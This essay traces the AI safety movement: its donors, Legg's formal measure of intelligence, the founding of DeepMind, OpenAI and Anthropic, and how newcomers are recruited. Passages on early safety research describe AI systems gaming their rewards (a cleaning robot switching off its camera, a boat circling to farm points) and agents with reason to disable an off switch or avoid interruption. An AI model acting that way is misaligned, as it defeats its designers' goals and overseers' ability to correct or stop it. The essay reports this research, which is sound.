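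For a few months in 2022 the field had a third donor. In February the foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund. Beckstead led the foundation, and MacAskill advised the fund. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly $1 billion. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, on AI and other subjects such as pandemics. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund's staff resigned, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost their funding to apply to it, which made the field even more dependent on one donor.

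Some recent grants are much larger than those of a decade ago:

- In February 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals.
- Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it has granted $36 million to Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated OpenAI's agents, as Stan reports.
- Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that closed in October 2026, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer.

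A full total for 2026 would be hard to compile because many employees of AI companies give through donor-advised funds, which let donors take the tax deduction now and choose the charities later. Moskovitz and Tuna spend far more on health than these sums. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts their promised support for GiveWell's recommendations at $4.5 billion over three years.

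### Anthropic's founders and staff

The next large source of money is Anthropic, an AI company whose seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. When the company filed to go public in October 2026, each held about 240 million shares, worth some $14 billion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). The filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). In November, investors paid a higher price for the shares, which raised the value of the same pledges to $112 billion.

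In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) distinguishes the founders' pledges from the company's Public Benefit Fund and from employees' gifts, which Anthropic matches with up to three shares for each share given. The table values all three at the closing price on 23 November, $87.64 a share. The figures for employees' gifts are based on estimates by TechCrunch.

| Source of the gift | Approximate value | What could delay or reduce it |
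|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $118 billion | They are not legally binding, and the founders cannot sell all their shares for up to a year |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has set no timetable for giving the money away |
| Anthropic's match for employees | $49 billion | It depends on the employees' own gifts |
| Employees' pledged shares | $21 billion | Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |

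Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that two of the founders, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, got to know each other as students while discussing which charities do the most good. Their employees' interests are broader than AI. In July, *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reported a wave of gifts to improve the lives of farm animals. Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, which Canelakes counts as policy spending, not charity.

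Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan points out that this projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Even a twentieth of that amount would be $2 billion a year, many times what Open Philanthropy and Tallinn gave to AI safety in 2023.

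### What donors can influence

Many of the people who fund criticism of AI companies also have a financial stake in them. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. FTX invested about $500 million in the company the next year. Coefficient Giving has promised a malaria charity some of the future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026).

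Funders and researchers have also had personal ties. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers who also advised Open Philanthropy. One was Amodei, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who also later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and joined Anthropic the following year. Disclosure lets outsiders take such ties into account, but it doesn't give people who distrust a funder another source of money.

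Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the stock market's valuation of AI companies. The claim fits expected donations better than existing grants, since Moskovitz first became rich through Facebook. As the new money arrives, someone who wants to argue that Anthropic should stop training new models may have to seek funding from people who would have less to give if the company stopped.

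Donors already influence which questions researchers study. Through *Project Tailwind*, the foundation Coefficient Giving is looking for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". This may fill real gaps, but it also means that a funder has decided what the gaps are. In May 2026 the researcher Dan Braun complained on LessWrong that jobs and funding favour unambitious projects (*Dan Braun's Shortform*). He gave no data, though many readers upvoted the comment. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, questioned whether more ambition would have helped. He thought the effort to work out what happens inside neural networks had probably been bad for the field, because it drew people away from other work and its ambitious mood made the research worse.

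The evidence that money discourages criticism is mostly testimony. In 2021 Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper criticising research on existential risk. They wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators over it, and that they had argued with colleagues about whether funders might stop supporting them and their institutions. Their account shows that people feared losing funding, which can be enough to keep a junior researcher quiet, but not that a funder punished anyone. Thorstad's experience is evidence against the claim, because he first circulated his case against the intelligence explosion as a working paper of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy funded.

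In 2016, Karnofsky admitted that his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community might form an "echo chamber" that exaggerated the importance of AI risk, although he did not think this was a fatal problem. He also warned that people paid to study the misuse of AI would have an incentive to attract attention to it. The same concern applies to the press. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is paying for coverage of AI.

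His main defence was that bold philanthropy depends on personal judgement. A committee that funded only what everybody agreed on would have missed AI risk in 2012, as he himself did. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026), in *Gilded Giving 2026*, object to all large-scale giving because it leaves public questions to rich people who are "accountable to almost no one". Personal judgement may find neglected causes sooner than a committee would, but outsiders still have no way to overrule it when it is wrong.

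More donors would help if they judged projects independently. Lightcone Commons, a new platform run by the organisation behind LessWrong, lets several funders share the cost of a project and choose which evaluators to trust. An applicant rejected by one donor can then turn to another, but if every donor follows the same few evaluators, applicants have almost as few options as before.

Donors who disagree may also lose their money at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a great deal invested in AI. One person replied that money for AI safety would matter much less after such a crash. That would be true if AI had stopped improving, but share prices can fall while it continues to advance.

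## How the argument entered AI research and AI companies, from 2008

Thiel, Tallinn, Musk and Moskovitz all paid for research on the dangers of superintelligence and also invested in companies trying to build AI at least as capable as people. The first of these companies, DeepMind, started in London in 2010. One of its three founders was Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had finished his doctoral thesis, on superintelligent machines, in Switzerland two years earlier.

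### Legg's measure of intelligence

In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) complained that writers on AI rarely explain what intelligence is. He compared definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". He then turned this definition into an equation.

An agent, which may be a person or a program, acts in an environment such as a game. After each action it receives an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well it is doing. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in one environment, and Legg included only environments where this total cannot exceed 1. The agent's intelligence is the sum of its scores in every environment that a computer could describe, with simpler environments counting for more:

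intelligence of agent π = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. If one environment needs ten bits and another needs twenty, a perfect score in the second adds as much to the sum as a score of about 0.001 in the first.

Legg justified the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. He imagined a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who answers yes gets the note, so a sensible player soon says yes every time, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive. Legg did not want to call that player more intelligent, so his measure gives higher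 scores to agents that expect simple patterns to continue, which works on average.

The theory behind the measure came partly from Solomonoff, who had worked out in the 1960s how an ideal reasoner would predict a sequence. Legg's supervisor, Marcus Hutter, extended this to an ideal agent called AIXI, which weighs every computable environment that fits its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No future machine could score higher on Legg's measure than a version of AIXI. AIXI would need infinite computing power, but Legg could prove theorems about it, which nobody could do with Good's ultraintelligent machine.

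No one can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. The measure also ranks Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a program that can only learn to predict endless strings of zeros or ones, because chess takes a much longer program to describe. Legg admitted that this was counterintuitive, but he wanted to measure general ability, which Deep Blue lacked.

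A more serious difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so a change of language can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. Legg expected the effect to be small for very capable machines. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the measure is biased unless the choice of language is restricted. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. By 2011 Legg was at DeepMind and still working on the problem. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the definition into a practical test. They argued that researchers could not reliably measure progress towards general intelligence without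 a more precise definition.

Legg's equation allows any reward, so an agent that pursues a harmful reward scores as high as one that pursues a good reward equally skilfully. His definition therefore assumes something close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In his last chapter, Legg quoted Good on the intelligence explosion, praised the Singularity Institute, and warned that people who waited until superintelligence looked imminent would have too little time to prepare. In the same chapter, he also suggested using his measure to breed more intelligent programs by artificial evolution.

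### DeepMind finds its investors

Legg met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer, at University College London, where Hassabis was studying memory and imagination. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task that people can do. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis spent a year seeking an invitation to the Singularity Summit because he wanted a minute with Thiel, who funded the summit. In his talk at the summit in August 2010, Hassabis proposed using the brain's general methods, such as replaying experiences during sleep, without copying its wiring.

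Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, according to *Book Review*, which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise et al., 2023) adds that Hassabis had planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised. At the 2009 Summit, Thiel had said his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline.

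Tallinn, who had become interested in AI risk through Yudkowsky's writing, invested in two later rounds and came to own about 1% of the company. Musk invested after a lunch at SpaceX, where he told Hassabis that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines could follow people there, which Musk had not considered.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for at least $600 million. Facebook had offered the founders more but would not accept their two conditions: no military use, and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Hassabis had told his staff that staying independent was the best protection against dangerous uses of their work. According to Metz and colleagues, he felt he had to sell because large companies were offering researchers so much money, although Hodson writes that DeepMind still had plenty of cash. Hodson's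 anonymous sources describe a contract that gave an ethics board control of any AGI, but all three founders reportedly sat on that board, so it was less independent than the one they had asked for.

The argument entered AI research through Switzerland, London and San Francisco. DeepMind had its first investors four years before Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The book had more influence on the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind's main rival.

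### OpenAI and the fear of DeepMind

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, published the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject and repeated its argument about instrumental convergence. He wrote that a machine might wipe people out without any ill will, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands. His second post called for regulation.

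Three months later Altman was planning to build the machine himself. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of messages from Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, includes an email Altman sent Musk on 25 May. He had been wondering whether people could stop the development of AI, and thought "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit. In June he proposed a five-person governing board of Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Moskovitz and himself.

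The emails show that Musk and Altman had agreed on OpenAI's main features a month before the quarrel that a popular account treats as its origin. At Musk's birthday party that July, Google's Larry Page called him a "specieist" for preferring people to digital life. Musk later described the insult as "the last straw", but the quarrel can at most have strengthened his resolve.

OpenAI opened on 11 December 2015. Musk had insisted on announcing a commitment of $1 billion because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside Google's spending. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI later published, he wrote that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. A few days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

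These private messages are better evidence of the founders' motives than a public mission statement, though the founders were also recruiting and had reason to describe their rival dramatically. The messages are poor evidence about DeepMind. Nando de Freitas, who had reported to Hassabis, called most of the claims about it "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024).

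Musk and Altman planned for OpenAI to spread AI widely so that no single person or company would control it. Within a week of its founding, the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). The dispute depended on how quickly AI would improve, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about in 2008. If AI improves slowly and many groups keep pace, they can restrain one another, but if one system can leap ahead, publishing the research may help the most reckless group. An acquaintance sent Musk the essay when OpenAI was three weeks old. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it made sense to become less open as AI got closer and that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk agreed.

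The founders soon feared one another as well. In 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk that the structure he proposed for OpenAI could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports. They reminded him that they had started OpenAI to prevent a dictatorship by Hassabis. Musk left in February 2018.

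### Thought experiments become machine-learning problems

Stuart Russell thought the danger came from how researchers in his own field defined their task. They built machines to achieve a fixed objective as well as possible, which works badly if the objective is slightly wrong and the machine is very capable. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed a machine that aims to satisfy people's preferences, starts out uncertain what those are, and learns about them from what people do. Open Philanthropy had given about $5.5 million in 2016 to start his research centre at Berkeley.

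Russell and three Berkeley colleagues worked out one benefit of this uncertainty in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot first lets an owner who knows the plan's value decide, the owner will switch it off when the plan is bad, and the average rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

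This is close to what Yudkowsky had proposed in *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, but in a form that other researchers could check and extend. It also shows when waiting stops helping. If the owner chooses wrongly 40% of the time, waiting is worth 2 points, the same as acting at once. A robot that has become certain of its owner's wishes also gains nothing by waiting, even if it is wrong about them.

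*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, started from the systems researchers already had. It describes five kinds of accident, with a cleaning robot as the running example:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its camera.
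- **Limited oversight:** people cannot check everything the robot does, so it must learn from occasional feedback.
- **Unsafe exploration:** the robot experiments with a wet mop and tries it on an electrical socket.
- **Unfamiliar conditions:** the robot applies what it learned in an office to a factory, where the same behaviour is dangerous.

Reward hacking let researchers observe the problem in Bostrom's paperclip story, in which a machine does exactly what its programmers specified, with results they never wanted. In December 2016 OpenAI described a program trained to play a boat-racing video game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

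The idea of a machine that resists its off switch went through a similar change. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute published *Safely Interruptible Agents* in 2016. In their example, a robot gets a reward for sorting boxes indoors and a larger one for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person has to stop the robot and bring it in. The robot may learn from these interruptions that going outside brings less reward, and stay indoors even in good weather. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some standard learning methods avoid this bias and that others need only a small change to avoid it.

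Researchers could now run experiments and publish the results at ordinary AI conferences without first deciding whether they believed in an intelligence explosion. But the experiments left out the most frightening part of the original stories, a machine more intelligent than the people trying to correct it. The boat could not hide its behaviour or stop anyone from changing the scoring, so fixing it is weak evidence that people could correct such a machine.

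### Anthropic leaves OpenAI

After Musk left, OpenAI needed money. It created a for-profit company beneath the nonprofit and took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. By then Amodei had joined OpenAI and was leading its work on GPT-3, a large language model. Amodei and other researchers thought the Microsoft deal was making OpenAI too commercial and asked the board to remove Altman, according to five people who spoke to Metz and colleagues. When this failed, they left, and in 2021 about fifteen people started Anthropic.

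Amodei gave a different account in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He denied leaving over the Microsoft deal or over commercialisation as such, and said the disagreement was about how to do these things and whether he could trust the leadership. The accounts agree that he wanted a company with a different attitude to safety.

Anthropic's first funding round raised $124 million, and its early money came largely from people who shared that concern, such as Tallinn and Moskovitz. Training large models soon cost more than such backers could provide. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI after its deal with Microsoft, came to depend on two of Microsoft's competitors. In 2023 Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion.

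### Superintelligence becomes a company goal

In its early public documents, OpenAI mostly wrote of AGI or "digital intelligence". In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that AI could exceed experts in most fields within ten years and do as much work as one of the largest corporations. They asked for international oversight of superintelligence. That July OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team that would work on controlling such systems. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike complained that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the company was starting to aim beyond AGI at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

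In June 2024, Sutskever co-founded his next company, Safe Superintelligence. It announced that safe superintelligence was its only goal and product, and that it would sell nothing else first.

Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised everyone a "personal superintelligence". He had adopted the goal without accepting the warning that superintelligence could be dangerous. In 2016 a New York Times researcher told Musk's office that Zuckerberg had called Musk's fears "hysterical" and thought machines would never be "superhuman" unless people really messed something up. Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" is an assistant that helps its owner, which is quite different from superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. A company's use of the word is therefore weak evidence that its leaders believe Bostrom's argument.

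### Did fear of superintelligence speed it up?

Metz and colleagues call it a paradox that the people who say they worry most about AI are among the most determined to build it. Some critics accuse them of bringing the danger closer. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find its first large investor. Altman and Musk then started OpenAI because they feared DeepMind, and people who distrusted OpenAI's leaders started Anthropic. One LessWrong member, commenting on the published emails, argued that DeepMind had faced no real competition and that Musk had dramatically intensified the race.

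The emails contain some direct evidence of this. On the day OpenAI opened, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The founding researchers' salaries rose from $175,000 to $275,000 the next day. Seven years later, the success of ChatGPT made Google hurry to release its own chatbot. Safety research contributed to that success. In 2017, Leike, Legg, Amodei and three colleagues published a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly to give machines goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into a helpful chatbot.

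Others were already speeding up AI development for ordinary commercial reasons. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students showed how well a neural network could recognise objects in photographs, and then auctioned their services. Baidu had first offered $12 million, and Google won at $44 million. Neither company needed a theory of superintelligence to see the value of deep learning. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Without OpenAI, the large companies would still have had the money, the researchers and a reason to compete.

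The founders reply that if somebody is going to build the machine, careful people should lead. Legg made a version of this argument in 2008, when he told Yudkowsky that a group that was not first would probably have no influence. Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's third founder, told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction in his position, because the aim was to reduce the harms of AI without giving up its benefits.

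The strength of this reply depends on how rivals respond. Suppose a reckless company has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 10% chance. If the careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if the added competition makes both companies hurry and raises both their risks by more than a third, joining increases the overall risk. Nobody has measured how much a careful company reduces the risk by joining, or how much the added competition raises it.

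The reply could also justify starting new companies indefinitely. Each new group of founders judged the existing companies unsafe and added another competitor, but they cannot all be the most careful. Their safeguards have also weakened under pressure. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023 because it no longer trusted him, investors and employees forced it to reinstate him within five days.

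The case that worried founders sped up AI at least somewhat is strongest for OpenAI, because its founders wrote down their motive at the time and its products visibly changed what Google did. But another LessWrong member suspected that Musk would have found a different reason to build AI himself. It is much harder to tell whether the worried founders brought superintelligence closer by months or by years, or whether the companies that would otherwise have led would have spent anything on safety. Hassabis now describes the result as "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). He fears a race to the bottom among the leading companies and wants governments to regulate them.

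## How newcomers meet the ideas

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic picked up the argument from books, blogs, friends and conferences. People who came later found a more organised path from reading groups through paid fellowships to jobs, and one foundation, Coefficient Giving, pays for much of it. Its team that funds such programmes gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by Asya, who belongs to the team. The team's 11 members are a third of the foundation's grant-makers for AI.

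The case for spending so much on recruitment is that someone who devotes a career to the problem, but takes a little time to bring in an equally talented friend, contributes almost two careers of work instead of one. This depends on how readily talented people change course, and it cannot be advice for everyone, because no research would get done if everyone only recruited.

### From a first book to a job

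Ryan Kidd went through nearly every stage of the path. At school he read LessWrong, the rationalists' forum, and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, but he did not expect human-level AI soon. He met the idea again around 2020 through effective altruism. While studying for a physics doctorate, he helped run the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland, and his interests moved from climate change to nuclear winter and then, after he read Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, to AI. He took an introductory course on AI safety. Bostrom's institute turned him down for a job, but he got into the pilot of MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers. He met Karnofsky and many future colleagues at a workshop in Berkeley. While still a fellow, he sent one of the MATS organisers a plan to improve the programme, and he has helped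 lead it since late 2022.

Asya collected eight stories like this from people whose work Asya considers valuable, so the stories exclude everyone who tried and gave up. The order of events varies. Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. Eight years later he joined MATS, then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Another person found the career advisers 80,000 Hours through a web search, joined the effective altruism group at Oxford and came round to AI safety after many arguments with friends there.

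| Stage | Example | What it asks | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | LessWrong, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | Free time | Arguments and a shared vocabulary |
| Group or course | Student groups, BlueDot Impact's online courses | A few hours a week | Guided reading, discussion and friends |
| Career advice | 80,000 Hours | Willingness to change plans | Free advice and a list of vacancies |
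| Fellowship | MATS | Several months' work, after a competitive application | A mentor, a stipend and contacts |
| Job | METR, Redwood Research | Ability to work with little supervision | A salary and influence on the field |

Fellowships are open to more people than most academic posts. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programmes that pay a stipend or cover costs, and most require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning. But many accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

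Employers still complain of a talent shortage. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit with 35 staff that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, offers up to $503,000 a year, and its founder, Beth Barnes, says a lack of talent limits its growth more than a lack of money does (金融界, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*, 2026). This shortage can coexist with a surplus of beginners looking for work, because a senior researcher can supervise only a few of them. Organisations short of senior people therefore hire those who need little supervision and reject the rest, who then have nowhere to gain experience.

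Many people finish an introductory course and find no next step. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, from December 2026, described several months of mostly unsuccessful applications in AI safety. By then he had read so many project descriptions that he analysed them to find out which subjects people in the field considered most promising.

Some newcomers now enter AI safety without meeting the arguments about superintelligence. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports LinkedIn's finding that vacancies in AI safety rose by 91% in a year. But the label "AI safety" covers analysts who enforce company rules and specialists in child safety, who can do their jobs well without having heard of an intelligence explosion.

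### What the recruitment figures show

In 2023 Asya's team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Each could name up to four influences, unprompted. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, 12% named effective altruism conferences, and 11% (37 people) named Yudkowsky's writing. Only 12 people named Bostrom's writing, although his book was a bestseller published by a university press.

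The team also found that 60% of respondents had named at least one programme or organisation it was funding. This is weaker evidence for the programmes than it looks, because the team chose the respondents, partly to evaluate its own grants, and most of them had already stayed in the field. People who would have entered the field anyway will still name the student group they joined.

These answers concern careers, and people may have first heard of the ideas elsewhere. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, about 31% traced their involvement to LessWrong, according to Longterm Wiki. Only 4% named the site in 2023. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the drop does not prove that LessWrong has lost influence. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that websites introduce people to the subject and other people persuade them to work on it.

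BlueDot Impact's 2022 course on AI alignment raised the share of its participants working on AI safety from 5% to 37%, according to the title of a June 2024 post listed in LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding*. MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in the field and that 10% founded organisations. But people apply to these programmes because they already want such jobs, and MATS picks the applicants most likely to succeed. A fairer test of the programmes' effect would compare applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed.

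Not every programme can match the rate that MATS reports. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were due to finish technical research fellowships in 2026. If 80% of them stayed, they would need at least 1,600 jobs. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the whole field had about 1,100 full-time workers and that its technical staff was growing by 21% a year, which would add only about 130 jobs. Some fellows attend several programmes or already have jobs, and new money may create more posts, but the gap is very wide.

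### How many people work on AI safety

That total of 1,100, from September 2025, consists of about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100 respectively. The new figures come from a list of organisations, with staff numbers estimated from their websites. People who worked at two of the organisations disagreed with their entries. One said Russell's centre at Berkeley had about 18 technical staff, not 10. The other thought only about a quarter of the 25 people listed for a Cambridge centre should count.

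MATS paid for a fuller survey in spring 2026. In *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), the contractor who gathered the data explains why a headcount is difficult. One funder held senior positions at four organisations, and a scholarship programme for young researchers devoted perhaps 10% to 25% of its effort to AI. The contractor worked on AI safety for weeks but was not on any organisation's list.

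Estimates are least certain for the AI companies. The 2025 count included 15 technical safety researchers and 10 governance staff at OpenAI. According to Mentat, the columnist Parmy Olson found about 200 safety staff there and about 373 across four companies, or 3.4% of their employees. The eightfold difference at OpenAI is probably due more to different definitions of safety work than to hiring.

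### Ahmed and colleagues on how the community sustains itself

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues studied these routes in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They argue that effective altruists, longtermists (who give great weight to the far future) and students of existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a network with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography, meaning that the researchers observed the group's practices and described how they fit together. Ethnography can show how a community works, but it cannot measure how many people changed their minds.

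Ahmed and her colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading forum papers on how to make the models safer. The early part of this account closely resembles Hobbhahn's story. Ahmed and her colleagues then describe four places where the community recruits people and produces knowledge.

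Web forums and career advice lead readers to apply for and take jobs at companies, universities and policy groups. Those who are hired return to the forums with news, research and complaints. In July 2024, forum members were using what they had learned about OpenAI to criticise 80,000 Hours, a career adviser that had sent people to work there. Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, argued on the site that 80,000 Hours should stop listing jobs at OpenAI.

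Forecasting turns a vague worry into a number that is easy to repeat. Hendrix (2024) recalls in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone at one of his meetings on AI for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Forecasts also affect careers inside the community, since a student who expects human-level AI within five years has little reason to begin a five-year doctorate.

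Research papers circulate in both the forums and the companies. Engineers read them and try out the methods, and later papers study the models those engineers build. Researchers often post their work on a forum first, so its members can influence a result before academic reviewers see it.

**Prize competitions** pay outsiders to join the discussion. In 2022 the Future Fund put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if AGI arrived by 2070. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%, and similar sums for changing its estimate of when AGI would arrive. Entrants could publish elsewhere, but the fund directed them to post or link their work on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum or the Effective Altruism Forum. The contest offered money to sceptics as well as believers, which counts against the charge that such prizes only buy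 agreement. But the fund's own opinion was the starting point, and entrants had to persuade the fund in order to win.

Ahmed told Hendrix that some professors had accepted Future Fund money to reduce their teaching without asking what ideas lay behind it. She also said that forum members had advised one another not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. If so, outsiders may mistake several projects from one network for independent ones. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* also warns that close ties and reliance on reputation could produce a monoculture, and proposes that researchers publish their materials so that strangers can check them.

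Ahmed thinks lawmakers should spend their time on present harms instead of speculative ones, so she is not a neutral observer. Her paper appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday about power in AI, and one of its editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. Critics find much the same closed arrangement in AI safety. Her description may still be accurate, and some insiders agree with part of it. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) complained most about overly theoretical arguments and insularity when asked about the community's biggest mistakes.

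### Votes, jargon and paperclips

LessWrong readers vote on each post, and popular posts stay visible longer. Votes from members with many points count for more, so people the community already trusts have the most say over what newcomers see. Arnold's complaint about OpenAI received 272 points and 71 comments, while BlueDot's figures on what became of its students, posted two weeks earlier, received 7 points and 3 comments. Members upvote what they want to discuss, which is often not what would help them judge their own recruitment.

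Shared vocabulary lets members skip several pages of explanation by writing "x-risk" or "orthogonality", and it lets newcomers who have learned the words join in. But people can also use a word without being able to reconstruct the argument behind it. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that people may leave a discussion confused and still believe the conclusion. It quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who said that incorrect arguments produce "incorrect beliefs which lead to useless solutions".

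The paperclip example shows how an argument can lose its conditions as it spreads. In 1998, Bostrom used an example about park benches to argue only that great intelligence need not bring sensible goals. In his 2003 version, he used paperclips and added that the machine would resist any change to its goal, but he limited this claim to machines with an explicit top goal.

Most people now know a shorter version of the story, in which someone tells a machine to make paperclips and it destroys the world. In 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz turned this version into *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is the machine and gradually uses up the universe. The game makes single-minded pursuit of a number feel natural, even enjoyable. It does not explain why a real AI would have such a goal, and it leaves out Bostrom's condition about explicit goals.

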